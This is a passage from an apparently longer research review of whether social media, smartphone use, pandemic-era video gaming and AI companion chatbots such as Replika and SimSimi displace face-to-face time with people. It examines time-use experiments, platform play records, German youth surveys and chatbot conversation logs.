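Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, has done much of the research on whether social media displaces time with people. In *Two tests of social displacement through social media use* (2018), Hall, Kearney and Xing followed a national panel of 2,774 Americans from Generation X from 2009 to 2011, when many people their age were joining Facebook. The study counted getting out of the house, visiting friends, talking on the phone and attending meetings of non-religious groups as direct contact, according to the University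 of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact*.

People who had adopted social media in 2009 had less direct contact in 2011, which looks like displacement. The researchers thought this result was probably spurious, because even a trivial difference can reach statistical significance in such a large sample, and because the adopters had no less contact than others in 2009 or 2010. The second reason doesn't rule out displacement, since if people lose touch slowly, a difference would appear only in a later year. Still, an effect that appears in one year out of three is weak evidence for a large loss of contact, and people whose social media use grew over the period tended to gain in well-being.

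The second test covered a much shorter period. The researchers texted 116 people, half of them students, five times a day for five days and asked what they had been doing in the previous ten minutes. People who had been on social media earlier in the day were no less likely to be talking to someone face to face later, or to be in contact with someone close to them. This is reasonable evidence that scrolling at lunch does not make people less likely to have a conversation in the evening. But each participant described at most 250 minutes, all within one week, so the study could not detect a friendship that fades over a year because neither friend calls. Hall, Kearney and Xing regard the choice of time scale as a critical open question.

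### A month without social media

To find out what social media displaces, Hall, Johnson and Ross, in *Where Does the Time Go?*, randomly assigned daily users to carry on as normal or to give up Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Snapchat for one, two, three or four weeks. Every evening for 28 days, participants filled in a diary dividing 16 waking hours among 19 activities. The final sample was 135 people with a median age of 20, who completed 3,026 usable diaries. When they were free to use social media, they averaged 72 minutes a day on it.

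| Activity | Minutes on days with social media | Minutes on days without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 99 | 133 | +34 |
| Child care | 33 | 52 | +19 |
| Cooking and cleaning | 36 | 47 | +11 |
| Browsing the internet | 24 | 33 | +9 |
| Sleep during the 16 hours | 38 | 47 | +9 |
| Driving and commuting | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Socializing at work or school | 29 | 22 | −7 |
| Time with close friends and family | 113 | 108 | −5 |

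Time with close friends and family fell by five minutes, a drop small enough to be chance. If social media had been taking time from them, people should have spent more time with them during the fast. Most of the extra time went to work and chores, and people reported worse days when they worked more. In the University of Kansas' *Study reveals how we spend our time during a social media fast* (2018), Hall described the alternative to social media as "Stuff you feel neutral about or wouldn't enjoy doing anyway."

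Child care is a duty but also time with people, and many parents would mind if social media took 19 minutes a day from it. But the table partly compares different people, and 69% of participants had no children, so a few more parents among the abstainers could have produced the 19-minute gap. The researchers also compared 69 participants with themselves, on and off social media. In that smaller but fairer comparison, only two activities increased significantly: work, by 32 minutes, and browsing the internet, by 6.

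Functional similarity explains this result only moderately well. Browsing, the nearest substitute, took up only a few of the 72 minutes, and time spent on television and video games did not change significantly. The marginal-activities principle fits better if people mostly check social media in the gaps of a working day, when they are bored or avoiding something.

Among participants who commented on their contact with others, two-thirds said they had communicated more by other means during the month. One said they "had to actually go out and interact with people". The rest felt less in touch because they could no longer see what their friends were up to. The diaries do not show an increase in contact, but they recorded only minutes of socializing, so they would not show whether a participant had swapped small talk for a proper conversation.

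The experiment has two limits that matter more for AI companions. First, the researchers removed 31 people who failed to stay off social media for more than four days, and those are the people one would check for dependence. Second, as Hall and colleagues point out, people who stop using a medium may not return to what they gave up when they started using it. For example, a person who drifted away from a friend in 2012 cannot restore the friendship by deleting an app for two weeks.

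### Talking through a phone and looking at one

Stevic and colleagues thought earlier results conflicted because researchers had combined different kinds of phone use. They surveyed 833 adults in Germany in spring 2018 and 461 of them again four months later. They separated communicative use (calling family and friends, emailing, messaging and posting) from non-communicative use (activities such as reading news, watching videos, searching for information and looking at other people's profiles). Participants rated how often they did each on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day), and estimated how many minutes they spent in person with family and with friends on an average day.

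In simplified form, the model for friends was:

log(minutes with friends in summer) = 0.37 × communicative use − 0.28 × non-communicative use + minutes with friends in spring and other characteristics

Because the model predicts a logarithm, each coefficient translates into a percentage. A person one point higher on communicative use would spend e^0.37, or about 1.45, times as long with friends. The coefficients for family were 0.25 and −0.20. Converted in the same way, they give these differences:

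| Compared with a similar person | Time with family | Time with friends |
|---|---|---|
| One point higher on communicative use | 28% more | 45% more |
| One point higher on non-communicative use | 18% less | 24% less |
| One point higher on both | 5% more | 9% more |

Participants averaged about 48 minutes a day with friends, so 24% less is roughly 12 minutes less. Neither kind of use predicted a change in how close people felt to their family or friends.

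The last row of the table is the most realistic, because people who do a lot of one kind of phone use generally do a lot of the other (correlation 0.74). For them, the two effects nearly cancel out. The estimates of the separate effects depend on less typical people, such as someone who watches videos all day and never messages anyone. When two measures overlap this much, a statistical model can also exaggerate the contrast between them. In addition, 45% of the original participants dropped out, and heavier phone users were more likely to leave. Stevic and colleagues describe the effects as rather weak, but their direction makes sense and agrees with the national survey of internet users by Kraut's group.

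### A decline that began before Facebook

If social media takes little time from friends, something else must explain why people see less of each other. Hall charted official time-use surveys from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and the fall began well before social media existed, according to the University of Kansas article *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says*.

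This means social media can't have started the decline, though it could have contributed later. If it had contributed a lot, the decline should have become steeper as more people joined, unless another cause weakened at the same time. The decline was steady, which is evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Hall's preferred explanation is work and commuting. People who work longer hours spend more of their leisure alone. When the pandemic freed many from their commute, they spent the time working, and Hall notes that they "didn't spend it socializing with each other". This suggests that more free time isn't enough to restore contact during a disruption. Somebody who spends those hours with an AI companion may be giving up very little company, since they would probably have spent them working. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who weaved my behavior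 cocoon?*, reach a compatible result from British time-use data for 2016 to 2020. Using digital media for work seemed to crowd out other activities, while using it for leisure tended to go with more of them, though this may be because active people do more of everything, online and off.

Hall and Liu (2022) conclude in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* that social media most likely displaces other media, and that there is very little direct evidence that it displaces time with people. The claim about other media is the less well supported of the two. In the month-long experiment, participants who gave up social media gained far more time for work than for other media, and their television viewing did not change significantly.

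Hall and Liu also explain why displacement can seem obvious when it isn't happening. Suppose Anna scrolls for two hours a day and sees friends once a week, while Ben scrolls for half an hour a day and sees friends three times a week. Anna may work night shifts, which would account for both differences. To show that scrolling reduces Anna's time with friends, a researcher would have to find that she sees them less in weeks when she scrolls more than usual. National trends are even less informative, because the people who scroll more may not be the ones who go out less.

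The causation may also run the other way. According to *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, people who have less company may turn to social media to distract themselves, to escape or to connect, and only connecting is likely to make them less lonely. If that is right, much of the apparent displacement comes from people who already lacked company turning to screens.

### Blocking the internet on the phone

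The best recent evidence for displacement comes from *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people used an app that cut off all internet access on their phones for two weeks. The 467 participants were between 18 and 74 years old, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. They could still call and text on their phones, but could not use email, social media, news apps or a browser.

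Participants' attention, mental health and well-being improved on average, and 91% improved on at least one of the three. Part of the explanation seems to be how they used the time. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that participants "spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature". We would expect this if phone use displaces time with people, and it is a stronger kind of evidence than a survey because the researchers changed the phone use themselves.

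Castelo's participants saw more of their friends and Hall's abstainers did not, perhaps because Hall's abstainers could still use the internet on their phones. Someone who gives up Instagram but keeps a working smartphone can read the news on the bus instead, and Hall's participants did browse more. Without mobile internet, that person can't do this either and may talk to whoever is around. Castelo's block also left calls and texts working while removing most of what Stevic and colleagues count as non-communicative use, so Castelo's results are consistent with theirs.

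However, people who go offline for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, which could affect what they report. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* adds that only 57% of participants installed the app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. As in Hall's experiment, the results give the least information about the people who found it hardest to stop. Overall, phones do seem to take some time away from being with other people, mostly through solitary use, and giving up a single app seems to recover little of it.

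### Why AI companions may differ

The forecast based on functional similarity is less reassuring for AI companions. Much of what people do on social media is closer to people-watching than to conversation, so a web page can replace it fairly well. A person who tells Replika about a bad day is having a conversation, and the closest alternatives are calling a sister, messaging a friend or chatting with a flatmate. If people drop whatever meets the same need less conveniently, AI companions should replace some of those conversations.

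The distinction between kinds of phone use points to the same conclusion. People who message their friends probably see more of them partly because they use messages to arrange to meet. Chatting with an AI companion resembles messaging, since the user types and reads replies, but the user can't arrange to meet the companion, so chatting doesn't lead to more face-to-face contact in this way.

The television study suggests that casual contact would go first. Children kept visiting friends but lost some of their casual company, and teenagers kept going to the cinema because their friends were there. By analogy, companion users would probably give up late-night calls and idle chat sooner than Sunday lunch or choir practice. A chatbot is a closer substitute for a user who mainly wants to be heard than for one who wants a friend to sit next to.

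The forecast could still be wrong. Functional similarity explained only a small part of where the time went in Hall's experiment, and using AI for companionship may mostly replace television, online forums or lying awake. People who have no one to call also have few conversations for AI to replace, at least at first.

Results from social media cannot settle whether chatbots take time away from people, and neither can asking users whether a chatbot has replaced their friends. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* measures displacement in that way, and cautions that the answers are perceptions, not a record of behaviour. Researchers have begun to run experiments. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people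 in person than those who gave them up for a day, even though most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

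## What did the pandemic do to gaming and other home media use?

From March 2020, lockdowns closed schools, offices and cafés in much of the world and left people with more time at home. Video games offer some of the best evidence on how people spent that time, because gaming platforms log play automatically. Many games also let people play together online, so researchers could check whether people who lacked company turned to those games.

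In 2020, some psychologists expected lockdown to push vulnerable people into harmful gaming, while others recommended games as a remedy for loneliness. Almost all the evidence on both sides came from surveys in which people estimated how much they played.

### A surge on Steam

Vuorre, Zendle and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-Scale Study of Changes to the Quantity, Quality, and Distribution*, used records from Steam, the leading platform for PC games, to compare 2019 with 2020. For each of the 500 games that were most popular in 2019, they obtained the peak number of simultaneous players on each day of both years, then added these daily peaks together.

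In 2019, the total barely changed between March and June. In 2020, it rose sharply from mid-March, peaked in early April and was back at about its January and February level by late June. A slower rise began around October. Vuorre, in *Changes to video game play during the COVID-19 pandemic*, gives the monthly averages, in millions of players:

| Type of game | February 2019 | April 2019 | February 2020 | April 2020 |
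|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer | 3.79 | 3.74 | 3.87 | 4.80 |
| Single-player | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The April figure was about 30% higher in 2020 than in 2019. The surge looks temporary, as its rise and fall roughly followed the strictness of government restrictions in the countries where most Steam players live.

However, the total could have returned to normal without every player doing so. Like the total minutes in the invented town, peak counts rise both when more people play and when the same people play for longer. Peak counts also depend on when people play, which makes them even harder to interpret. If players who used to log on at different times all start to log on at eight in the evening, the peak rises although nobody plays for longer. Vuorre and colleagues accept that a wave of new players may have come and gone, and that the totals could hide longer play by some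 individuals.

### Were players looking for company?

Vuorre and colleagues concluded that multiplayer games drove most of the increase. In the April weeks with the largest increases over 2019, these games had 1.14 million more players, while single-player games had only 0.19 million more. This suggests that people may have been looking for company.

But multiplayer games already had more than ten times as many players. In percentage terms, single-player games grew more between April 2019 and April 2020, by 50% compared with 28% for multiplayer games. Between February and April 2020, multiplayer games grew slightly more, by 24% compared with 20%. The comparison with the previous April is fairer because single-player games lost players between February and April 2019, and would probably have lost some over the same months in 2020 without the pandemic.

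People therefore seem to have played more games of every type, with little sign that they were especially looking for company. The type of game only roughly indicates whether they were, since people can play a multiplayer game without speaking to anyone, or play alone while chatting with friends on another service.

There is better evidence that broken routines mattered. Between February and April 2020, the number of people playing multiplayer games rose by 26% on an average weekday (from 3.83 million to 4.81 million) but by only 16% on an average weekend day (from 4.31 million to 4.98 million). We would expect this pattern if people were filling hours that school, work and commuting used to take up. The gap between weekdays and weekends remained smaller than in 2019 for the rest of the year, even in summer, when the total was close to normal. The change in when people played therefore seems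 to have outlasted the increase in how much they played.

### More players or longer play?

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers published *The Relationship Between Lockdowns and Video Game Playtime* (Zendle et al., 2023). They used records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games. The records cover 251.88 billion hours of play on computers and phones in 184 countries, from January 2020 to early December 2021. The researchers matched them with a University of Oxford database that tracks eight kinds of restriction in each country, including school closures, stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings. They estimated how closely each restriction was associated with total playing time, the number of players and the time per player.

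They report the results as r², the share of the ups and downs in one thing that another accounts for. An r² of 0 means that a restriction accounts for none of the variation in play, and an r² of 1 means that it accounts for all of it. The researchers treat anything below 0.04 as too small to matter in practice. These are the results for four nationwide restrictions:

| Restriction | Total playing time | Number of players | Time per player |
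|---|---|---|---|
| All schools closed | 0.048 | 0.057 | below 0.001 |
| All but essential workplaces closed | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Stay-at-home order with exceptions for essentials and exercise | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Borders completely closed | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

School closures accounted for 5.7% of the variation in the number of players but less than 0.1% of the variation in time per player. This is the pattern expected if closures drew in new players without increasing how long each person played. It contradicts the common fear that children who already played would, on average, play much longer once their schools closed. Limits on gatherings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either figure, which is further evidence that people did not play mainly for company.

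The number of players also grew steadily over the two years, and this trend had an r² of 0.34, about six times that of school closures. The trend might reflect people who started playing in lockdown and kept playing, but it might equally reflect growth that was already under way or more games using Unity's software. The records begin in January 2020, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

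### How far to trust the result on playing time

An r² does not measure how large an effect was while a restriction lasted. A rare restriction can't account for much of two years' variation, even if it changed behaviour a lot for a few weeks. For example, the strictest stay-at-home orders were associated with a larger increase in time per player than ordinary ones (0.25 standard deviations compared with 0.17). Yet their r² was lower (0.003 compared with 0.013), presumably because fewer countries used them or kept them for long. A standard deviation here is the typical distance between a country's playing time at any point and its own average.

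Governments also tended to impose several restrictions at once. Suppose that a country closes its workplaces and borders, orders people to stay at home and restricts travel between regions. The effects in the researchers' model simply add up:

0.24 + 0.28 + 0.17 + 0.12 = 0.81 standard deviations

By this estimate, time per player in a full lockdown was well above the country's usual level, although the effect of any single restriction would be too small to count as important. The increase could still be only a few minutes a day if playing time normally varies little, and the published results do not give it in minutes. The finding that playing time did not increase is therefore well supported for school closures but less so for lockdown as a whole.

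Unity's records also don't link a person's play across games. If a girl who plays one game for an hour a day adds an hour of a second game when her school closes, she doubles her playing time, but the records count her as two players with an hour each. Her extra play then looks like a new player. Zendle and colleagues think it's more likely that new people started playing, because they know of no reason why school closures would make existing players switch rapidly between games. But a player can create this error by trying just one more game, which is an ordinary thing to do with a free afternoon.

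The average can also stay the same while a few people get into trouble. Suppose 100 people play for an hour a day. During a lockdown, 50 newcomers join and play for half an hour each, while ten of the original players increase from one hour to three and a half. The average is still one hour, because the newcomers lower it as much as the ten heavy players raise it. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data cannot rule it out. Their records also leave out game consoles and any game built with other software, such as Fortnite.

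### What people said about their own play

Surveys from the same months often found much larger increases. Partala (2022), in *Digital Gaming During the Early COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 146 regular gamers in the United States, Europe and India how many hours a week they had played before and during the restrictions. On average, they reported 9.8 hours before and 17.9 hours during. Many said they played to cope with boredom, stress or loneliness.

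Vuorre and colleagues cite a larger British survey, with a sample designed to resemble the population, that found gaming rose by only about 12 minutes a day in the second week of lockdown. Play soon returned to its earlier level. The British figure differs from Partala's partly because it includes people who hardly play at all. Partala's participants had also volunteered for a questionnaire called "Gaming and the coronavirus", and people whose gaming had changed had more reason to be interested. They answered only once, in late May or early June 2020, so they had to recall how much they had played in the winter.

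People are poor judges of their own screen use even in normal times, and a crisis gives them a ready-made story about how it changed. The word "dependence" is also ambiguous. *COVID-19 Lockdown Restrictions and Online Media Consumption in Germany* cites an online survey of 6,416 people in China in which 46.8% reported becoming more dependent on the internet during lockdown. Some may have meant that they could not stop using it, and others that they now needed it for lessons and groceries.

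Comparisons between separate surveys are not much more reliable. *Problematic Internet Use among Adolescents 18 Months after the Onset* found that 43.69% of 12- to 17-year-olds used the internet in a problematic way, and compared this with pre-pandemic rates from other studies, which ranged from 1.5% in Greece to 24% in Spain. Because results varied this much between studies even before the pandemic, one high figure after a lockdown is weak evidence of the lockdown's effect.

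### German children from 2019 to 2025

In September 2019, researchers at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf began a regular survey of about 1,000 children aged 10 to 17, each with a parent, for the health insurer DAK-Gesundheit. The first survey happened to provide a pre-pandemic baseline. Each time, the researchers invite earlier participants back and add new families to keep the sample representative. DAK-Gesundheit's *Falsche Freunde?!* (2026) gives the results of all eight surveys. The minutes below are school-day estimates by children who played games or used social media at least once a week.

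| Survey | Minutes of gaming | Minutes of social media | Children with gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 91 | 123 | 2.7% |
| April 2020 | 138 | 187 | No figure |
| November 2020 | 113 | 137 | 2.8% |
| May/June 2021 | 110 | 140 | 4.3% |
| June 2022 | 115 | 164 | 6.3% |
| August/September 2023 | 98 | 150 | 4.3% |
| September/October 2024 | 105 | 157 | 3.4% |
| September/October 2025 | 89 | 146 | 4.5% |

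In April 2020, regular players reported playing about 50% more on school days than in the previous September. At weekends, the increase was only 14%, from 166 to 190 minutes. This matches the Steam data but conflicts with the Unity data, in which school closures did not lengthen average play. The children may have overestimated their play, and the April survey was smaller and included only 824 earlier participants. Both results could also be correct if many children added a second game, because those children would report longer play while Unity counted them as extra players. I give this explanation some weight, though nobody seems to have tested it.

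Most of the increase in gaming had gone by November 2020. By 2025, regular players reported playing slightly less on school days than before the pandemic and much less at weekends (138 minutes, down from 166). The surge was temporary, although it took longer to fade than the one on Steam. An American survey cited in *Changes in Internet Activities and Influencing Factors for Problematic Internet Use* is consistent with this. It found no significant difference in teenagers' gaming time between 2019 and 2021, while the time they spent watching videos grew by up to 23 minutes a day.

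Social media use looks more like a lasting change, since children still reported 23 more minutes on a school day in 2025 than in 2019. But the timing makes it doubtful that lockdown caused most of this increase. Use had fallen to 137 minutes by November 2020, not far above where it started, then rose to 164 minutes by June 2022, when the pandemic was ending. New apps or a longer trend could explain the second rise just as well as lockdown could. Only one survey was done before the pandemic, so we can't tell whether use was already rising.

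### Gaming disorder rose later than gaming time

The last column of the table is closer to a measure of dependence. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as a pattern in which a person loses control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. The German children answered a questionnaire based on this definition, but a questionnaire can only approximate a diagnosis.

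The rate of gaming disorder did not follow playing time. It had barely changed by November 2020, a few months after the largest surge in play, and it reached 6.3% in June 2022, when regular players reported playing much less than in April 2020. The one-year requirement explains some of the delay, because a child who lost control of their gaming in April 2020 would not normally qualify that November, but it doesn't explain why the peak came more than two years after the first lockdown.

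The exact peak is uncertain. Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder*, analysed the first six annual surveys from the same project and put the peak in 2023, at 6.5%. DAK-Gesundheit gives 4.3% for that year, a difference of about 24 children in a sample of 1,083. Busch and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population and estimated missing ones statistically, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference. In both analyses, gaming disorder became more common during the pandemic and had not quite returned to its 2019 level by 2024.

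Busch and colleagues also followed individuals from one survey to the next, which shows whether the disorder became more common because more young people developed it or because fewer recovered. Between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, 1.7% of those without the disorder developed it, compared with 3.9% between 2021 and 2022. Of those who had the disorder in 2019, 36% still had it in 2020. In the following years, about 31% of those who had it at one survey still had it at the next.

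Suppose that 45 out of 1,000 young people have the disorder at one survey. At the earlier rates, the next survey would find about 32 cases:

955 × 0.017 + 45 × 0.36 ≈ 16 new + 16 continuing = 32

At the later rates, it would find about 51:

955 × 0.039 + 45 × 0.31 ≈ 37 new + 14 continuing = 51

The whole increase came from new cases, since recovery became slightly more common. This is the best evidence in the pandemic research on gaming that more people became newly dependent. About two-thirds of the young people with the disorder no longer met the criteria at the next survey, which suggests that most of this dependence did not last.

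It is harder to show that the pandemic caused the new cases. There was no similar group of children who escaped it, and the rate of new cases was lowest in the interval that included the first lockdown. If a few months at home were enough to cause the disorder, more cases should have appeared by the spring 2021 survey, but the rate was highest in the following year. The effects of stress and isolation might have built up slowly, or something else might have changed, such as the games themselves. The surveys were also 6 to 14 months apart, which makes the rates difficult to compare.

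The results for girls are better explained by a disruption. In 2019, 1.7% of girls had the disorder, compared with 4% of boys. The rate for girls doubled in 2020 and reached 6.1% in 2022, the same as for boys, before falling again. Since few girls had the disorder before the pandemic, the increase looks more like a new problem that receded as normal life returned than an old habit growing stronger. But the 6.1% represents only about 30 girls in one survey.

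Problematic use can also grow without a lockdown. *Zwischen Fortnite, TikTok und ChatGPT* (Wiedemann, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of children with risky but not yet disordered use of online videos rose from 13.4% in autumn 2024 to 21.4% a year later. The share with gaming disorder rose from 3.4% to 4.5% over the same year, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

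### Who was most at risk?

If the pandemic amplified existing needs, the people who developed problems should already have been struggling. In the German survey, young people who felt more stressed or played for longer were more likely to develop problems. The result for stress is less certain than the one for playing time because it relies on a short questionnaire with poor reliability.

A Chinese study by Teng and colleagues, published in 2021, is a more direct test because it measured depression and anxiety before the outbreak. According to *No Significant Changes in Addictive and Problematic Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the study followed 903 adolescents for six months. Both their gaming and their symptoms of gaming disorder increased. Those who were more depressed or anxious at the start tended to have more severe gaming symptoms later, but early gaming symptoms did not predict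 later depression or anxiety. *A systematic review of the impact of COVID-19 on the game addiction* reports 1,778 participants for what appears to be the same study, so the figure of 903 may leave out younger children.

The distress came first, and gaming problems grew most in the adolescents who had it, which fits amplification. In the HomeNet trial, by contrast, people who were lonelier or more depressed at the start did not go on to use the internet more. But everyone in HomeNet was learning to use something new, while most of the Chinese adolescents probably already knew that games could take their minds off things. The Chinese study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the pandemic strengthened the link. Depressed teenagers may drift into heavy gaming in ordinary years too.

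*Worsened Anxiety and Loneliness Influenced Gaming and Gambling during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that average gaming time among young adults in Sweden fell from 2.2 to 1.7 hours between the start of the pandemic and autumn 2021. The share with problem gaming also fell slightly. But 12.3% played more, and they were more likely than the others to say they had become lonelier, more depressed or more anxious. This could be amplification, but the loneliness may have been new, and it may have followed the gaming instead of causing it. Sweden had looser restrictions than most of Europe, so the average may not have fallen elsewhere.

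Other studies that followed the same people over time disagree about whether problems increased at all. *No Significant Changes in Addictive and Problematic Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* surveyed its participants three times and found no significant change. It also cites a study in which Chinese students reported less problematic gaming and social media use during the outbreak than before it. Widespread new gaming dependence in 2020 is therefore unlikely. The evidence better supports an increase among people who were already distressed, which an average across all participants could easily miss.

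### What older people kept

Children's old routines returned when they went back to school, but older people may have had less to draw them back to their earlier habits. In *Media Transitions in Later Life*, Fernández-Ardèvol, Ivan and Cortès (2026) surveyed the same 252 Romanian internet users aged 60 and over by telephone in 2016, 2018, autumn 2020 and 2023. Each time, participants reported how many minutes they had spent on various media the day before, which is easier to remember than a typical week several months ago.

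The researchers averaged the minutes across the media in each group. Multiplied back into daily totals, their medians are:

| Media | 2016 | 2018 | Autumn 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, radio and print in their traditional forms | 240 minutes | 240 minutes | 270 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Social networks and chat programs | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 22 minutes |

The extra half hour of television, radio and newspapers was temporary, much like Americans' reliance on the news after September 11, but the extra time on social networks and chat programs, where people talk to each other, lasted. In 2016 and 2018, at least half of the participants had used neither on the previous day, so a median of 20 minutes means that many people had taken up a new daily activity or greatly expanded an occasional one. This is the clearest sign of lasting adoption in the pandemic research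 covered here.

The pandemic may have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Between 2016 and 2023, the share of Romanians over 60 who used the internet rose from about 20% to 70%. But the participants' use of chat and social networks had not grown between 2016 and 2018, so a steady trend does not explain the jump by 2020. Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues describe the pandemic as a push that sped up the transition without dramatically changing it, which seems about right.

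The sample was far from typical, since the participants were among the first people of their age in Romania to go online and most had been to university. More than two-thirds of the original 800 had dropped out by 2023. People who took to video calls may have been more willing to keep answering questions about media, which would exaggerate the lasting increase.

People who increased their use of chat and social networks were slightly more likely to have also increased their use of television, radio or newspapers, so the increases did not come at the expense of these media. People who were more satisfied with life were also more likely to have increased their use of chat and social networks, as the rich-get-richer hypothesis predicts. But the analysis used their satisfaction in 2023, so keeping in touch may have made them more satisfied.

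In the same study, neither widowhood nor retirement predicted an increase in any kind of media use. If habits depend on their surroundings, losing a husband or wife should change media use more lastingly than a lockdown does, because the old routine never returns. The finding counts somewhat against that prediction, but the group of 252 may have included few new widows and widowers. With two or three years between surveys, the researchers could also have missed someone who spent every evening online for six months after a death and then stopped.

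## What happened to chatbot companionship in the pandemic and in later crises?

The evidence on AI companions is much thinner than the evidence on gaming, where platforms logged billions of hours of play in lockdown. It consists mostly of company figures, samples of conversations and interviews with users. It begins with Replika, which the Russian entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda created in San Francisco after her closest friend died in a road accident. She started with his old text messages, hoping to build a chatbot that could write like him.

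### The surge in April 2020

Half a million people downloaded Replika in April 2020, the largest monthly gain in its three-year history, and traffic to the app nearly doubled. Lever (2020), in *Getting by in the pandemic with help from (virtual) friends*, reports that more than seven million people had downloaded it by early May. That averages just under 200,000 downloads a month since the launch, so April's total was about two and a half times the average. Kuyda said that people were also joining from France and Italy, although the app worked only in English.

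As in the invented town, traffic could have doubled because new users joined, because existing users chatted more, or both. There were easily enough downloads for new users to account for the whole increase, but only if many of them kept chatting.

Most people who try Replika don't seem to become regular users. By June 2020, at least seven million people had downloaded it, but only hundreds of thousands used it regularly. Even if regular users numbered close to a million, about six in seven people had stopped using the app or used it only occasionally. At the same rate, no more than about 70,000 of April's newcomers would have become regular users. The number could be higher, because many earlier downloaders had years to lose interest and the newcomers had more free evenings.

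The gap is even larger for Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft developed in China. Lever reports that it had talked with more than 660 million people, while The Independent's *‘Much less demanding and more manageable’* reports 10 million active users in China.

*Replika in the Metaverse* puts Replika's total at over 10 million users as of 2022. If Lever's figure counts users the same way, about three million people joined in the 20 to 32 months after the surge, or roughly 100,000 to 150,000 a month. This is slower than the average before May 2020 and far below the April peak, so the surge was probably temporary. But both totals are rounded and include everyone who deleted the app.

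None of these figures covers retention or users' earlier habits, and there was no comparison group. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, published in March 2020, analysed reviews of Replika and written answers from its users, and found that users described four kinds of support, including companionship. Company was therefore an established use of the app when the newcomers arrived, but the study can't show whether they already had the same need.

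During the surge, Replika also added conversations about COVID-19, and Woebot, a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, redesigned its programme for people anxious about the pandemic. Some of the extra use may have come from these changes and the publicity the apps received, as well as from lockdown itself.

### Libby Francola and Micah

Libby Francola, a 32-year-old from the outskirts of Houston, had just split up with her boyfriend when the virus reached her neighbourhood and everyone went into quarantine. It had been her first serious relationship in five years. Alone in her bedroom, she came across an online video about Replika. She spent the day messaging the app about her problems, hopes and anxieties, and the next day she began paying $8 a month to talk with it aloud. She named it Micah, after an imaginary boyfriend she had when she was young.

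Lockdown could explain why Francola tried the app. She was sceptical about it and had no habit of talking to chatbots, and if she had been able to go out with friends after the breakup, she might never have watched the video to the end. It is equally plausible that lockdown amplified an existing need. She wanted somebody to talk to because of the breakup, and the name suggests that she had found comfort in an imagined partner long before. The name is weak evidence, though, since many children have imaginary companions and don't go on to use a companion app as adults.

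According to Lever, however, Francola downloaded Replika to get through lockdown and the loss of her job. Lever doesn't mention a breakup. By June Francola was managing a team at a call centre, so she may have found new work, or one of the accounts may be inaccurate. If all the details are right, she went through lockdown, a job loss and a breakup within a short time. No one else could say which of them led her to Micah, and she might not know either.

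Her story doesn't establish dependence either. Francola said she felt very connected to Micah and worried that an app could replace real people. But she also told Lever that Micah encouraged her to "go out and test my limits". Neither account covers what happened when she tried to chat less, or whether she still used the app after Houston reopened.

Other users had company at home. Conrad Arkham, a bartender in Tennessee, had a girlfriend who had her own Replika. Steve Johnson, an officer in the Texas National Guard, sometimes felt guilty about putting more of his emotions on his wife and talked to the app instead. This wish to spare other people is common in research on later crises, and it can lead someone to a chatbot even when they have plenty of contact with others.

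### What people told chatbots

Conversation logs show what people wanted from a chatbot during the pandemic more directly than download figures do. *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) used logs from SimSimi, a small-talk chatbot that has run since 2002 and picks its replies from a database of earlier conversations. The researchers searched messages from 2020 and 2021 for words such as "lockdown", "vaccine" and "mask" in the five countries with the most English conversations (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Malaysia and the Philippines). They took each matching message with the ones just before and after it, which gave them 6,594 three-message blocks, or 19,782 messages.

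A statistical model sorted the blocks into 18 topics according to which words tended to occur together, and the researchers grouped these into five themes:

| Theme | Share of blocks | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the chatbot about COVID-19 | 30.6% | Whether it knew about the virus, what it thought, how many people had died |
| Preventive behaviour | 25.3% | Masks, vaccines, lockdown, social distancing |
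| The outbreak | 16.4% | The spread of the virus, Wuhan |
| Physical and psychological effects | 16.0% | Fear, deaths, symptoms |
| People and life in the pandemic | 11.7% | Small talk, good wishes, worries about family |

The researchers conclude that many people treated SimSimi as a source of information, although its makers had not designed it for that. Media system dependency theory would predict this, because people want to understand a threat. But about two-thirds of the blocks in the first theme belong to three topics that are mostly about SimSimi itself: whether it knew about the virus, what it thought of the pandemic, and how it was coping with quarantine. These questions look more like attempts to start a conversation than requests for advice, so the table may understate how much people wanted company.

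The researchers measured sentiment by counting positive and negative words. Users were more negative than positive about masks, lockdowns and their fears, and more positive than negative in small talk. Americans used more negative words than Filipinos (1.52% of words compared with 1.10%) and fewer positive ones, but the differences were small and the average block was only 12 words long. Users were also more negative with SimSimi than people were on Twitter in earlier studies, perhaps because a chatbot doesn't judge and no one else is reading.

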